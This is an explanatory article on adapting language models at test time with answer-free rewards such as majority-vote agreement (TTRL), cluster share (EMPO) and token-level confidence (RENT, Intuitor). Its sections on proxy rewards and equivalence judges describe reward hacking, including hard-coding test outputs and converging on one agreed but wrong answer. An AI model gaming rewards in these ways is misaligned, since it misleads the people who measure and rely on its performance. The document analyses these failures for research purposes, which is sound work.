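# Confidence and agreement as rewards for adapting language models at test time

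## Adapting a language model to questions that have no answer key

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a language model further on the questions it has to answer, without an answer key. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually relies on a key. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a program compares its final answer with the correct one, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Without a key, training needs another reward, usually either how often the model's separate attempts reach the same answer or how much probability the model assigns to the words it writes.

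Training without an answer key is appealing partly because human-labelled answers are expensive, and reliable ones are hard to get in fields where models approach expert level (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*). In an early result, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) roughly tripled one mathematics model's score on a 2024 American competition without showing it any answers. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes majority-vote training that improves a model for a while and then ruins it.

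The definitions will use the example of an engineer who has forty competition problems, each with a whole-number answer, and a model that solves some of them some of the time. She wants the model to do better on these forty problems but has no answer key.

### Rollouts, rewards and the update

She starts by sampling, say, eight complete responses to each problem from the model. Each response, called a rollout, contains some reasoning and a final number. The model draws every token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities, so the rollouts can differ. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over the responses it could give to a problem. A reward is a number attached to each rollout.

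The policy-gradient update shifts the distribution towards rollouts that did better than a baseline. In the form that Yang and colleagues give, the direction of the step is

∇J = average over rollouts of A(q, y) · ∇ log π(y | q)

where q is the question, y is a rollout, π(y | q) is the probability that the policy gives it, and A is its advantage, the reward measured against the baseline. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward enters only as a number. Nobody has to differentiate it, so a string comparison, a program run or a count of votes will do, and the update goes through in the same way whether or not the number tracks the truth.

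Where does the baseline come from? An older and still common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper behind a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It compares each rollout with the others for the same question:

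Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight rollouts on a problem earn 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each rewarded rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. If all eight earn the same reward, the numerators are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the step. (Dividing zero by zero would crash the program, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.)

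As a side effect, the division gives more weight to questions whose rollouts mostly get the same result, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes as a bias. If one rollout in eight is rewarded, its advantage is +2.65, but if four are rewarded, each gets only +1. Dropping the division removes the bias but weakens the signal from problems that the model almost always fails, which may be the ones worth learning from. If the reward is agreement and seven of eight rollouts agree, the division also gives the remaining one an advantage of −2.65, whether or not its answer is correct.

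Two further parts of GRPO limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its value at sampling time. The KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model, usually the model as it stood before training. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

summed over possible responses y, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model finds unlikely. GRPO subtracts β times this quantity from its objective. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, with 64 rollouts per question.

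The penalty can matter even when the rewards come from a real answer key. In the experiments of *Tulu 3* (2024), lowering β let the model drift further from its starting point, and more drift usually went with lower average scores across a broad set of tests. Current practice still varies, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves the penalty out. The penalty only keeps the model near its starting point and provides no information about which answers are right.

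Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For the next token it is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely, so it falls as a model becomes more certain. Yang and colleagues distinguish entropy from sequence surprisal, the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Both can serve as signals of confidence, but Yang and colleagues warn against reading either as a probability of being correct.

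### Three measures of accuracy

Researchers still need an answer key to measure whether training helped. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single samples, which Zuo and colleagues estimate from 16 responses per question in their main experiments. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples.

If a quarter of a model's samples on a problem are right, its pass@1 is 25%, and its pass@8, assuming independent samples, is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Its maj@8, unlike these two, also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they scatter over dozens of different numbers, the correct answer will usually win the vote with its quarter share. If half of all samples land on the same wrong number, the vote will usually be wrong, and drawing more samples makes a wrong result more likely.

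Training can therefore change one measure without changing another. *DeepSeekMath* tested its model on two mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning, and found that maj@k rose but pass@k did not. The paper interprets this as training making the model more likely to give correct responses it could already produce, with little sign of new ability. The reward model used in that training was built with the help of known answers, so the pattern is not limited to training without them.

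### Extra computation and changed weights

The engineer could also use more computation on each answer without changing the model's weights, the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour. She might sample 64 responses per problem and submit the most common number, or have a separate scoring model pick the best response. Zuo and colleagues call this test-time inference. Because the weights stay the same, the next problem takes just as much computation.

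Test-time training uses the samples to change the weights, so every later response comes from a different model, both on these forty problems and on anything else. She can combine the two approaches by adapting the model and then taking a vote among the adapted model's answers. A misleading vote at inference spoils one answer, whereas one in training alters the model that will produce the next set of votes.

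### Training on the test without seeing the answers

Training on an exam's questions normally invalidates the exam because the training data include the answers. Here the engineer sees only the text of the forty problems. For comparison, Zuo and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same test questions with the correct answers supplied. They call this leakage and treat it as an upper limit on what label-free training could reach.

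*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper in computer vision, classifies ways of adapting a model by the data each one needs. Ordinary fine-tuning needs labelled examples from the new setting, and domain adaptation needs the original labelled data alongside unlabelled new data. Fully test-time adaptation, the setting *Tent* addresses, needs only the trained model and the unlabelled new inputs. The paper also distinguishes two schedules. An online method predicts on a batch and then updates the model, so only later batches benefit. An offline method updates first and then predicts again on the same data. The engineer's forty problems are fixed in advance, so she can work offline, training on all of them before she asks for final answers.

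A score obtained this way describes a model that has practised on these questions, so it is not comparable with the score of a model that has not, and it does not show whether the gain carries over to other problems. The answer key can also influence the result through decisions about training, as when a researcher tries six settings and keeps whichever scores best against the key. Zuo and colleagues therefore list quantities that can be tracked without the key, such as entropy and the share of rollouts that give the most common answer, as guides to which version of the model to keep.

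### What can stand in for the key

A verifiable reward comes from a procedure that checks a response against ground truth (the independently known correct answer) or against the task's own rules. *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with such rewards. For mathematics problems, its program extracted the final answer and gave 10 points if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. Other programs checked whether a response obeyed stated constraints. Unit tests for code, proof checkers and game results can also provide verifiable rewards.

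A proxy reward is a measurable signal that stands in for correctness but doesn't always match it. A familiar example is the score from a reward model trained on human preferences, which draws on people's judgments but can still be high for a bad response. An intrinsic reward is a proxy that uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities. For example, the engineer could give 1 point to every rollout whose final number matches the most common one among the eight, which is roughly the method of Zuo et al. He et al. divide intrinsic rewards into those based on agreement between rollouts, like this one, and those based on the certainty of the model's predictions.

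Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of code that passes weak tests without being correct. If a sorting function is tested on only two lists, a program that stores the two expected outputs will pass without sorting anything. Even an external, deterministic checker can therefore reward incorrect code, just as a proxy can reward incorrect answers. Agreement is even easier to exploit, because a model that answered "7" to all forty problems would agree with itself perfectly.

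### Earlier forms of the idea

Training a model on its own confidence is a much older idea than language models. According to He and colleagues, it comes from the principle that, when classifying unlabelled data, the boundary between two categories should run through regions with few examples. A classifier is least certain near its boundary, so penalising uncertainty on unlabelled examples pushes the boundary away from regions with many examples. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio turned this into a training objective, entropy minimisation, in 2004. Pseudo-labelling, which treats a classifier's confident predictions as if they were correct labels, followed in 2013.

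*Tent* moved entropy minimisation to test time. Wang and colleagues ran a trained image classifier on unlabelled test images and adjusted it to make its predictions more certain. On a single image, this objective has a trivial solution, which is to assign all the probability to the class that is already most likely. They guarded against this by optimising over batches of images with shared parameters, and they changed only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of its parameters. On a benchmark of artificially corrupted photographs, error fell to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for a baseline that only re-estimated the normalisation statistics.

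Their digit experiments show that adaptation can either reduce or increase errors. A classifier trained on photographs of house numbers misclassified 18.2% of handwritten digits, and one pass of adaptation cut that to 10.0%. A classifier trained on handwritten digits misclassified 71.3% of house numbers, and adaptation raised that to 79.8%. Two experiments cannot establish why, but they suggest that sharpening predictions helps a model that is mostly right and harms one that is mostly wrong. A later survey, *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024), reports that adapting on high-entropy samples can hurt performance and that errors can accumulate as adaptation continues.

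Researchers first applied this idea to language models through voting. In 2022 Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning and returns the answer that most of them reach, without changing the model's weights. The same year Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning, keeping the chains that led to the majority answer. Zuo and colleagues regard the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote as the natural limit of such self-training. Their 2025 method used the vote as a reward and recomputed it from the updated model throughout training.

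All of these methods assume that confidence goes with correctness, an assumption that He and colleagues identify behind both certainty and agreement rewards. For entropy minimisation, Yang and colleagues split it into two conditions. The model must already give useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. Wang and colleagues showed this correlation directly for corrupted images, where predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates.

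Agreement correlates with correctness only across a whole set of questions, though, and the update acts on each question separately. Suppose the model's most common answer is right on 26 of the 40 problems and wrong on 14. Rewarding agreement strengthens the most common answer on all 40 by the same formula, and the engineer cannot tell which 14 are wrong.

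## Agreement between samples as the reward

Zuo and colleagues' test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is ordinary GRPO with a vote among the rollouts in place of the answer key. In their code repository, they point out that implementing TTRL in a working reinforcement-learning program requires only a new reward function. Theirs takes about a dozen lines of Python.

### The procedure

For each question the model writes 64 responses. The sampling temperature, a setting that makes the choice of tokens more random as it rises, was 0.6 for most models. It was 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math models (mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba) and for models that earlier training had already taught to reason at length. A program extracts the final answer from each response and counts how often each answer occurs. The most frequent one becomes the pseudo-label ŷ, and each rollout i with answer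 aᵢ gets the reward

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = ŷ, and 0 otherwise.

The most common answer becomes the label, however small its share. For example, a number given by six of the 64 rollouts becomes the label if no other number occurs more than five times. The published code breaks ties by choosing the answer that appeared first, so if all 64 answers differed, the first would become the label.

The update then uses only 32 of the 64 rollouts, which saves computation, while the vote still uses all 64. *SelectTTRL* (2026), a later method that changes only which questions are used for training, reports that the advantages are computed from the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the smaller group.

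The updated model then answers the questions again, and a new vote sets new labels. Zuo and colleagues ran this loop for 10 episodes on their largest set of mathematics problems and 80 on their smallest. A question's label can change from one vote to the next. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often this happens, as one of several warning signs that can be measured without an answer key.

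The label depends less on chance when more samples vote. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. A majority vote of nine samples picks the less common answer about 27% of the time, and a vote of 65 does so about 5% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that, for questions with two possible answers, this sampling error shrinks exponentially as the number of rollouts grows. Extra rollouts don't help if the more common answer is wrong.

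### One update worked by hand

Suppose the engineer's model produces eight rollouts on one of her forty problems. Five end in 12, two in 7 and one in 30. (For simplicity, the same eight rollouts serve for the vote and the update.) The label is 12, so five rollouts earn 1 and three earn 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.484, which gives

- each rollout ending in 12 an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77
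- each of the other three an advantage of (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29

With s for the share of rollouts that match the label, the two values are always

A(match) = √((1 − s) / s) and A(no match) = −√(s / (1 − s)).

These formulas depend only on s, and the correct answer played no part in choosing the label, so the engineer's program prints the same numbers whether the answer is 12 or 7. If it is 12, the update is the same as a labelled run would have made. If it is 7, a labelled run would have given the two correct rollouts +1.73 each, but TTRL gives them −1.29 each.

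The rollout that ended in 30 is wrong whether or not the label is correct, so TTRL is right to make it less likely. Zuo and colleagues rely on this when they argue that most rewards can be correct even when the label is wrong.

The strength of the update also depends on s. The positive advantages sum to 4 when four of eight rollouts agree, about 3.9 when five do, 2.6 when seven do, and 0 when all eight do, so learning on a unanimous question stops whether the shared answer is right or wrong. Training on the other 39 problems can still change the model's answers to this one, and learning on it resumes if the rollouts start to disagree again. Methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected responses also stop learning from unanimous questions. Wang and colleagues, for example, leave these questions out of the preference update because there is no rejected response to pair with.

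### Results

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on the questions of each benchmark and then tested it on the same questions. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems that range from easy to hard. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. They also used AMC, a set of somewhat easier competition problems, on which every model improved. The table gives pass@1 in percent before and after training for eight of the models they tested. A dash means they reported no GPQA result.

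| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B (without extended reasoning) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 → 13.3 | 43.9 → 61.6 | – |
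| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |

The best-known result is the rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, which is about eight more of the 30 problems. The gain seems repeatable. Zuo and colleagues later ran the training three more times and scored the model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and it solved 13, 13 and 14 problems.

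After training, the smaller mathematics model's AIME score on sampled responses rose from 7.7 to 15.8. Under greedy decoding, however, the trained model scored 20.0, the same as the baseline that Zuo and colleagues took from another paper. For this model and this exam, training seems to have made the random samples more reliable without increasing the number of problems that the model's single most likely response solves.

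Meta's Llama models and Mistral's models mostly gained less. Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled its AIME score, but the gain amounts to fewer than two extra problems, and Mistral-Nemo fell from near zero to zero. On MATH-500, both families gained between 5 and 18 points, compared with 37 and 40 for the two Qwen mathematics models. These results matter because other researchers doubt that findings on Qwen models carry over to other models.

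Scores on GPQA changed least, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fell by 1.4 points, although on 198 questions that could be noise. The multiple-choice format may partly explain these results. Wrong answers to a competition problem can take many different values, but GPQA has only four options per question, so even 64 random guesses would give at least one option 16 or more votes.

Zuo and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 followed nearly the same curve whether it was trained on the majority vote or on the correct answers. This comparison covers only one model and one benchmark, and the benchmark favours the vote. By the end of training, single samples were right 83% of the time, so the vote must have matched the correct answer on most questions, and the two runs were receiving largely the same rewards. A similar result on AIME, where the vote is wrong more often, would be stronger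 evidence.

Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so the model had not just memorised the winning answers. On MATH-500, replacing GRPO with PPO or with PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps, produced nearly the same learning curve. Single samples from the trained models also became more accurate than the starting model's majority vote, which had seemed a natural upper limit.

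### Easy and hard problems

MATH-500 problems range from level 1 (easiest) to level 5. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each level. Accuracy rose by 45 points at level 1, 43 at level 2, 40 at level 3, 26 at level 4 and 17 at level 5. They conclude that the model knows too little about the harder problems to learn from its own votes on them.

The starting scores complicate this reading. Before training, the model solved fewer of the easy level 1 problems (25.9%) than of the harder level 4 problems (32.5%), which is odd if difficulty was what held it back. Its level 1 responses averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624. Some of the gain on easy problems may therefore come from learning to finish and state an answer in fewer words rather than from better mathematics.

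### Failed runs

Zuo and colleagues report two causes of failure from their preliminary experiments, one of which is unsuitable settings. On AIME 2024, runs with the wrong temperature or batch size (the number of examples in each update) never stabilised, and their entropy stayed high throughout. For hard problems, they favour a temperature of 1.0 over 0.6 so that the model tries more approaches, and they recommend more episodes for small, difficult sets. The engineer could detect persistently high entropy without an answer key. The opposite failure, in which agreement rises while accuracy falls, would be harder for her to detect. According to He and colleagues, earlier work on Self-Rewarded Training, a method with the same majority reward, included a study of that kind of reward hacking.

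The other cause is too little prior knowledge of the task. TTRL has no mechanism for starting with easier test questions. The paper's evidence for this cause is the experiment on difficulty levels, but it shows smaller gains rather than failure, since even level 5 improved from 22.3% to 39.2%. Mistral-Nemo on AIME is a clearer case, because it gets fewer than one sample in a hundred right and so will rarely produce a correct majority.

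A rerun by another group suggests that TTRL fails more often outside competition mathematics. Wang and colleagues applied it to four Qwen models and one Llama model, testing each on six benchmarks. They used a fixed training budget and reported the final version of each model rather than the best one, since without an answer key nobody would know when to stop. On the four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose in 18 of 20 runs and the other two collapsed. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose in five of ten runs, fell in four and collapsed in one. In the worst completed run, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the MMLU-Pro questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

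In their rerun, Wang and colleagues had less reason to tune TTRL carefully because they were testing a competing method, and they voted with 32 rollouts, while Zuo and colleagues used 64. Still, the rerun's split between open-ended and multiple-choice questions is consistent with the weak GPQA results in the original TTRL paper.

### Rewarding the size of the cluster

The majority reward gives an answer with two votes the same 0 as an answer with one. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that this reduces the whole distribution of answers to a yes-or-no label and discards the rest. A softer reward appeared at about the same time as TTRL, in a method called entropy-minimised policy optimisation, or EMPO. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, sort the G rollouts for a question into clusters whose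 answers mean the same thing, and reward each rollout with its cluster's share:

rᵢ = (number of rollouts in the cluster of rollout i) / G

For the engineer's eight rollouts, the five 12s get a reward of 0.625 each, the two 7s get 0.25 each and the single 30 gets 0.125. After normalisation, the advantages are about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, compared with +0.77, −1.29 and −1.29 under TTRL. EMPO therefore penalises the 7s less than TTRL does, and the 30 more. This helps if the correct answer is the second most common, but hurts if only one rollout found it. If two answers tie for first place, EMPO rewards both equally, whereas TTRL has to pick one.

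The entropy in EMPO's name is semantic entropy, which is computed over the clusters, with p as each cluster's share of the rollouts. It measures how much the answers vary in meaning and ignores differences in wording. The average EMPO reward on a question is Σ p², which reaches its maximum of 1 when every rollout falls into one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero. Like the majority-vote reward, this softer reward is highest when all the rollouts agree, whether or not their answer is correct.

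Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could exploit this reward by becoming confident in wrong answers. As a precaution, they train only on questions whose semantic entropy lies between two thresholds. The answers are too scattered to trust if entropy is above the upper threshold, while further training adds little and risks overconfidence if it is below the lower one. A question on which the model is confidently wrong from the start falls below the lower threshold, so the filter neither reinforces nor corrects the error.

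TTRL trains on the test questions, but Zhang and colleagues trained models with EMPO on 20,000 other mathematics problems and then averaged their accuracy on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, while GRPO with the correct answers reached 46.8%. After training on questions from many subjects, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B rose from 32.1% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 54.5% for GRPO with answers. But five worked examples in the prompt brought the original model to 46.8%, so most of that gain was available without reinforcement learning.

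The method also needs a model whose answers are already reasonably consistent. When Zhang and colleagues started from Llama 3 base models, which have had no training in following instructions, the answers varied so much that training did not converge. When they started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy rose from 20.8% to 26.3%.

### Deciding when two answers agree

Before a program can count votes, it has to find the answer in each response and decide which answers are the same. Both steps are easy in competition mathematics, because the model is told to put its final answer in a marked box and a few rules are enough to match equal answers such as 0.5 and 1/2. He et al. note that many general tasks have no suitable criterion for voting, which limits where agreement rewards can work.

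For answers in free text, Zhang and colleagues used a second language model with 1.5 billion parameters to judge whether two answers were equivalent. To limit the number of comparisons, they checked each new response against only one member of each existing cluster. When they used an earlier, weaker judge, reward hacking was frequent during training. They do not describe what the model learned to do, but it could have exploited a judge that wrongly treated vague answers as equivalent, since vague answers would then form a large cluster and earn a high reward.

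The description of EMPO as "fully unsupervised" also needs qualifying, because the judge had learned from labelled data. Zhang and colleagues reply that the judge only compares the model's answers with each other and never assesses whether they are right. They also made the task easier by removing questions that contained "prove" or "proof" and questions with long reference answers. Essays and proofs have no short final answer to compare, and two good ones may have few sentences in common.

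Computer programs pose a similar problem, since two correct programs can look nothing alike. The usual solution is to run the candidate programs on the same inputs and compare what they return, as *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (2026) does. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) generates the inputs from the problem statement and rewards programs whose outputs match those of the others. Nobody supplies the correct outputs, so a program is judged only by whether it agrees with the others. If most of the candidates mishandle an empty list in the same way, a program that handles it properly loses the vote.

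When a question has several correct answers, counting votes can penalise some rollouts even if every rollout is right. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies this case, in which training should preserve varied solutions as well as favour correct ones. Suppose the engineer asks for any pair of whole numbers that satisfies an equation with many solutions. If five rollouts give one valid pair and three give another, the majority reward treats the three as errors and gives each −1.29.

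## The model's own certainty as the reward

A certainty reward summarises the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token in its response as a single number. It can be computed for any text, whereas a majority vote needs answers that a program can compare.

### The formulas

Let T be the number of tokens in a response, pₜ the model's distribution over possible next tokens at position t, and yₜ the token it drew there. The simplest certainty reward is the average entropy with its sign reversed:

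r = −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ)

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls training on this reward RENT. The EM-RL method in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sums the same entropies instead of averaging them, so every extra uncertain token lowers the reward.

A second version of EM-RL looks only at the tokens that the model drew. Its reward is the log-probability of the response, Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ). Dividing this by T gives the average log-probability, which other researchers have tested. Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, RLSC, rewards the raw probability of the whole response:

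r = p₁(y₁) · p₂(y₂) · … · p_T(y_T)

This formula comes from asking what a majority vote optimises. Voting favours answers that the model would give again, and the chance that two independent samples are identical is Σ π(y)². This is EMPO's Σ p² summed over whole responses instead of answers, and it equals the average of π(y) over the model's own samples.

Self-certainty measures how far each distribution lies from the uniform distribution U, in which all |V| tokens of the vocabulary are equally likely:

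r = (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1 / (T·|V|)) · Σₜ Σⱼ log(|V| · pₜ(j))

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) replace the usual reward in GRPO with this score and call the method Intuitor.

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The self-certainty is −¼ (ln 2.8 + 3 ln 0.4), or about 0.43. Neither number depends on which token the model draws, but the log-probability is −0.36 for the likely token and −2.30 for any of the others. It averages −0.94 over many draws, so it is a noisy estimate of the negative entropy.

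Entropy and self-certainty can rank two distributions in opposite orders because self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including tokens the model would almost never sample.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.4999, 0.4999, 0.0001, 0.0001 | 0.70 | 3.57 |

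In the last row, two tokens are almost equally likely. This row has the highest self-certainty in the table because the model assigns almost no probability to the other two tokens.

Length affects the raw probability most. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, while a hundred such tokens have a joint probability of 0.00003. The average log-probability is −0.105 in both cases. Suppose the engineer's model writes seven hundred-token responses and one ten-token response, all at 0.9 per token. With raw probability as the reward, GRPO gives the short response an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, whether or not the short one is correct. With the average log-probability, all eight get the same reward and the update is zero.

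Each of these scores can be computed from a single response, since the model produces the probabilities while writing it, but the update usually still needs a group of responses for its baseline. Prabhudesai and colleagues sample five per question, Agarwal and colleagues four, and Zhao and colleagues seven in their main runs, compared with 64 for the vote in TTRL.

RLSC samples 16 responses and uses no baseline. It weights each response by its probability, usually with a small constant added to steady the training. Li and colleagues give 0.1 as an example. With that constant, the hundred-token response above has a weight of 0.10003, and a response ten times less likely has almost the same weight. For long responses, the method is therefore close to ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own samples, and confidence has little influence.

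### RENT and the question of formatting

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models on benchmark questions without the answers. They tested the models on the same questions, except on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that has its own training questions. They also trained each model with a reward based only on whether the answer was in the required format. The table gives accuracy in percent before training, after training with the format reward, and after RENT.

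| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.7 / 15.0 / 16.8 | 0.2 / 1.5 / 3.3 | 17.9 / 24.0 / 26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6 / 53.3 / 54.8 | 6.1 / 8.6 / 8.2 | 20.6 / 28.2 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.8 / 55.8 / 59.7 | 2.6 / 5.4 / 7.2 | 24.7 / 27.1 / 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 74.4 / 75.6 / 81.0 | 9.2 / 11.7 / 14.5 | 24.4 / 27.6 / 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.2 / 77.4 / 82.3 | 11.0 / 15.6 / 27.0 | 31.1 / 33.8 / 36.5 |
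| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 83.4 / 87.3 / 88.2 | 14.3 / 15.4 / 16.7 | 22.5 / 34.0 / 40.0 |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons across the five benchmarks, so the models learned more from it than where to put the answer. But the format reward alone raised scores by an average of 2.8 points, about half of RENT's 5.7. Formatting probably matters most on GPQA, where five of the six models started below the 25% expected from guessing.

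On Qwen2.5-7B, RENT averaged 57.7%, compared with 55.9% for a majority-vote reward and 55.5% for Intuitor. The whole lead over voting comes from AIME, where RENT scored 27.0% and voting 17.2%, a difference of about three problems out of 30. A reward of 0 or 1 chosen at random averaged 52.8%, exactly what the format reward achieved, from a starting average of 50.2%. Some of the improvement on this model evidently requires no information about the quality of a response. (In a different setup, Zhao and colleagues found that random rewards badly damaged Qwen2.5-3B.)

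Prabhudesai and colleagues concede that RENT does not match training with the correct answers. They define the reward over every token in the response, but they also checked which tokens' confidence tracks accuracy before training. Confidence in tokens late in the response tracked accuracy much better than confidence in tokens near the start, though the final answer's tokens were not enough by themselves.

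### EM-RL and RLSC

Agarwal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 mathematics prompts and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming prompts, rather than on the test questions. They report that EM-RL roughly matched GRPO and another reinforcement-learning method, both trained on the same prompts with answers or tests, and beat them on LeetCode programming problems and two mathematics benchmarks. However, they used a validation set to stop every run early, which normally requires some questions with known answers.

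Llama-3.1-8B gained less from entropy minimisation than the Qwen models did. The method brought no improvement on a task that requires reasoning about an individual's values, and Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it suits tasks where a model's confidence correlates with correctness.

One group trained a model for *higher* entropy, with no other reward, and its scores also rose at first, before the model collapsed. If pushing entropy in either direction can raise scores for a while, an early gain is weak evidence that certainty was the useful part of the signal. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) criticizes Agarwal and colleagues for presenting results with only limited analysis of why the method works.

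RLSC used the least training, only 10 or 20 steps on AIME questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME and from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 26.8 points on MATH-500 but lost 3.4 on GPQA. Li and colleagues say that the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so part of the gain may come from fixing that. They also noticed that responses became shorter, which they describe as a move to concise reasoning. They did not measure the change, and the formula favours shorter responses anyway.

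### Intuitor and training with answers

Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 competition problems to compare two rewards, self-certainty and matching the correct answer. For Qwen2.5-3B, they also tried a majority-vote reward. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict a program's output.

| Model and reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
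|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 63.6 | 55.3 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| correct answers | 75.0 | 82.9 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| self-certainty | 75.0 | 87.3 | 19.0 | 57.4 |

On mathematics, training with self-certainty as the reward worked almost as well as training with correct answers for the 3B model, and as well or better for the 7B model. Other model families showed similar but smaller gains. On competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.6% to 47.6% with self-certainty, compared with 49.4% with correct answers. OLMo-2-7B rose from 30.2% to 37.2% with self-certainty, compared with 37.4% with correct answers.

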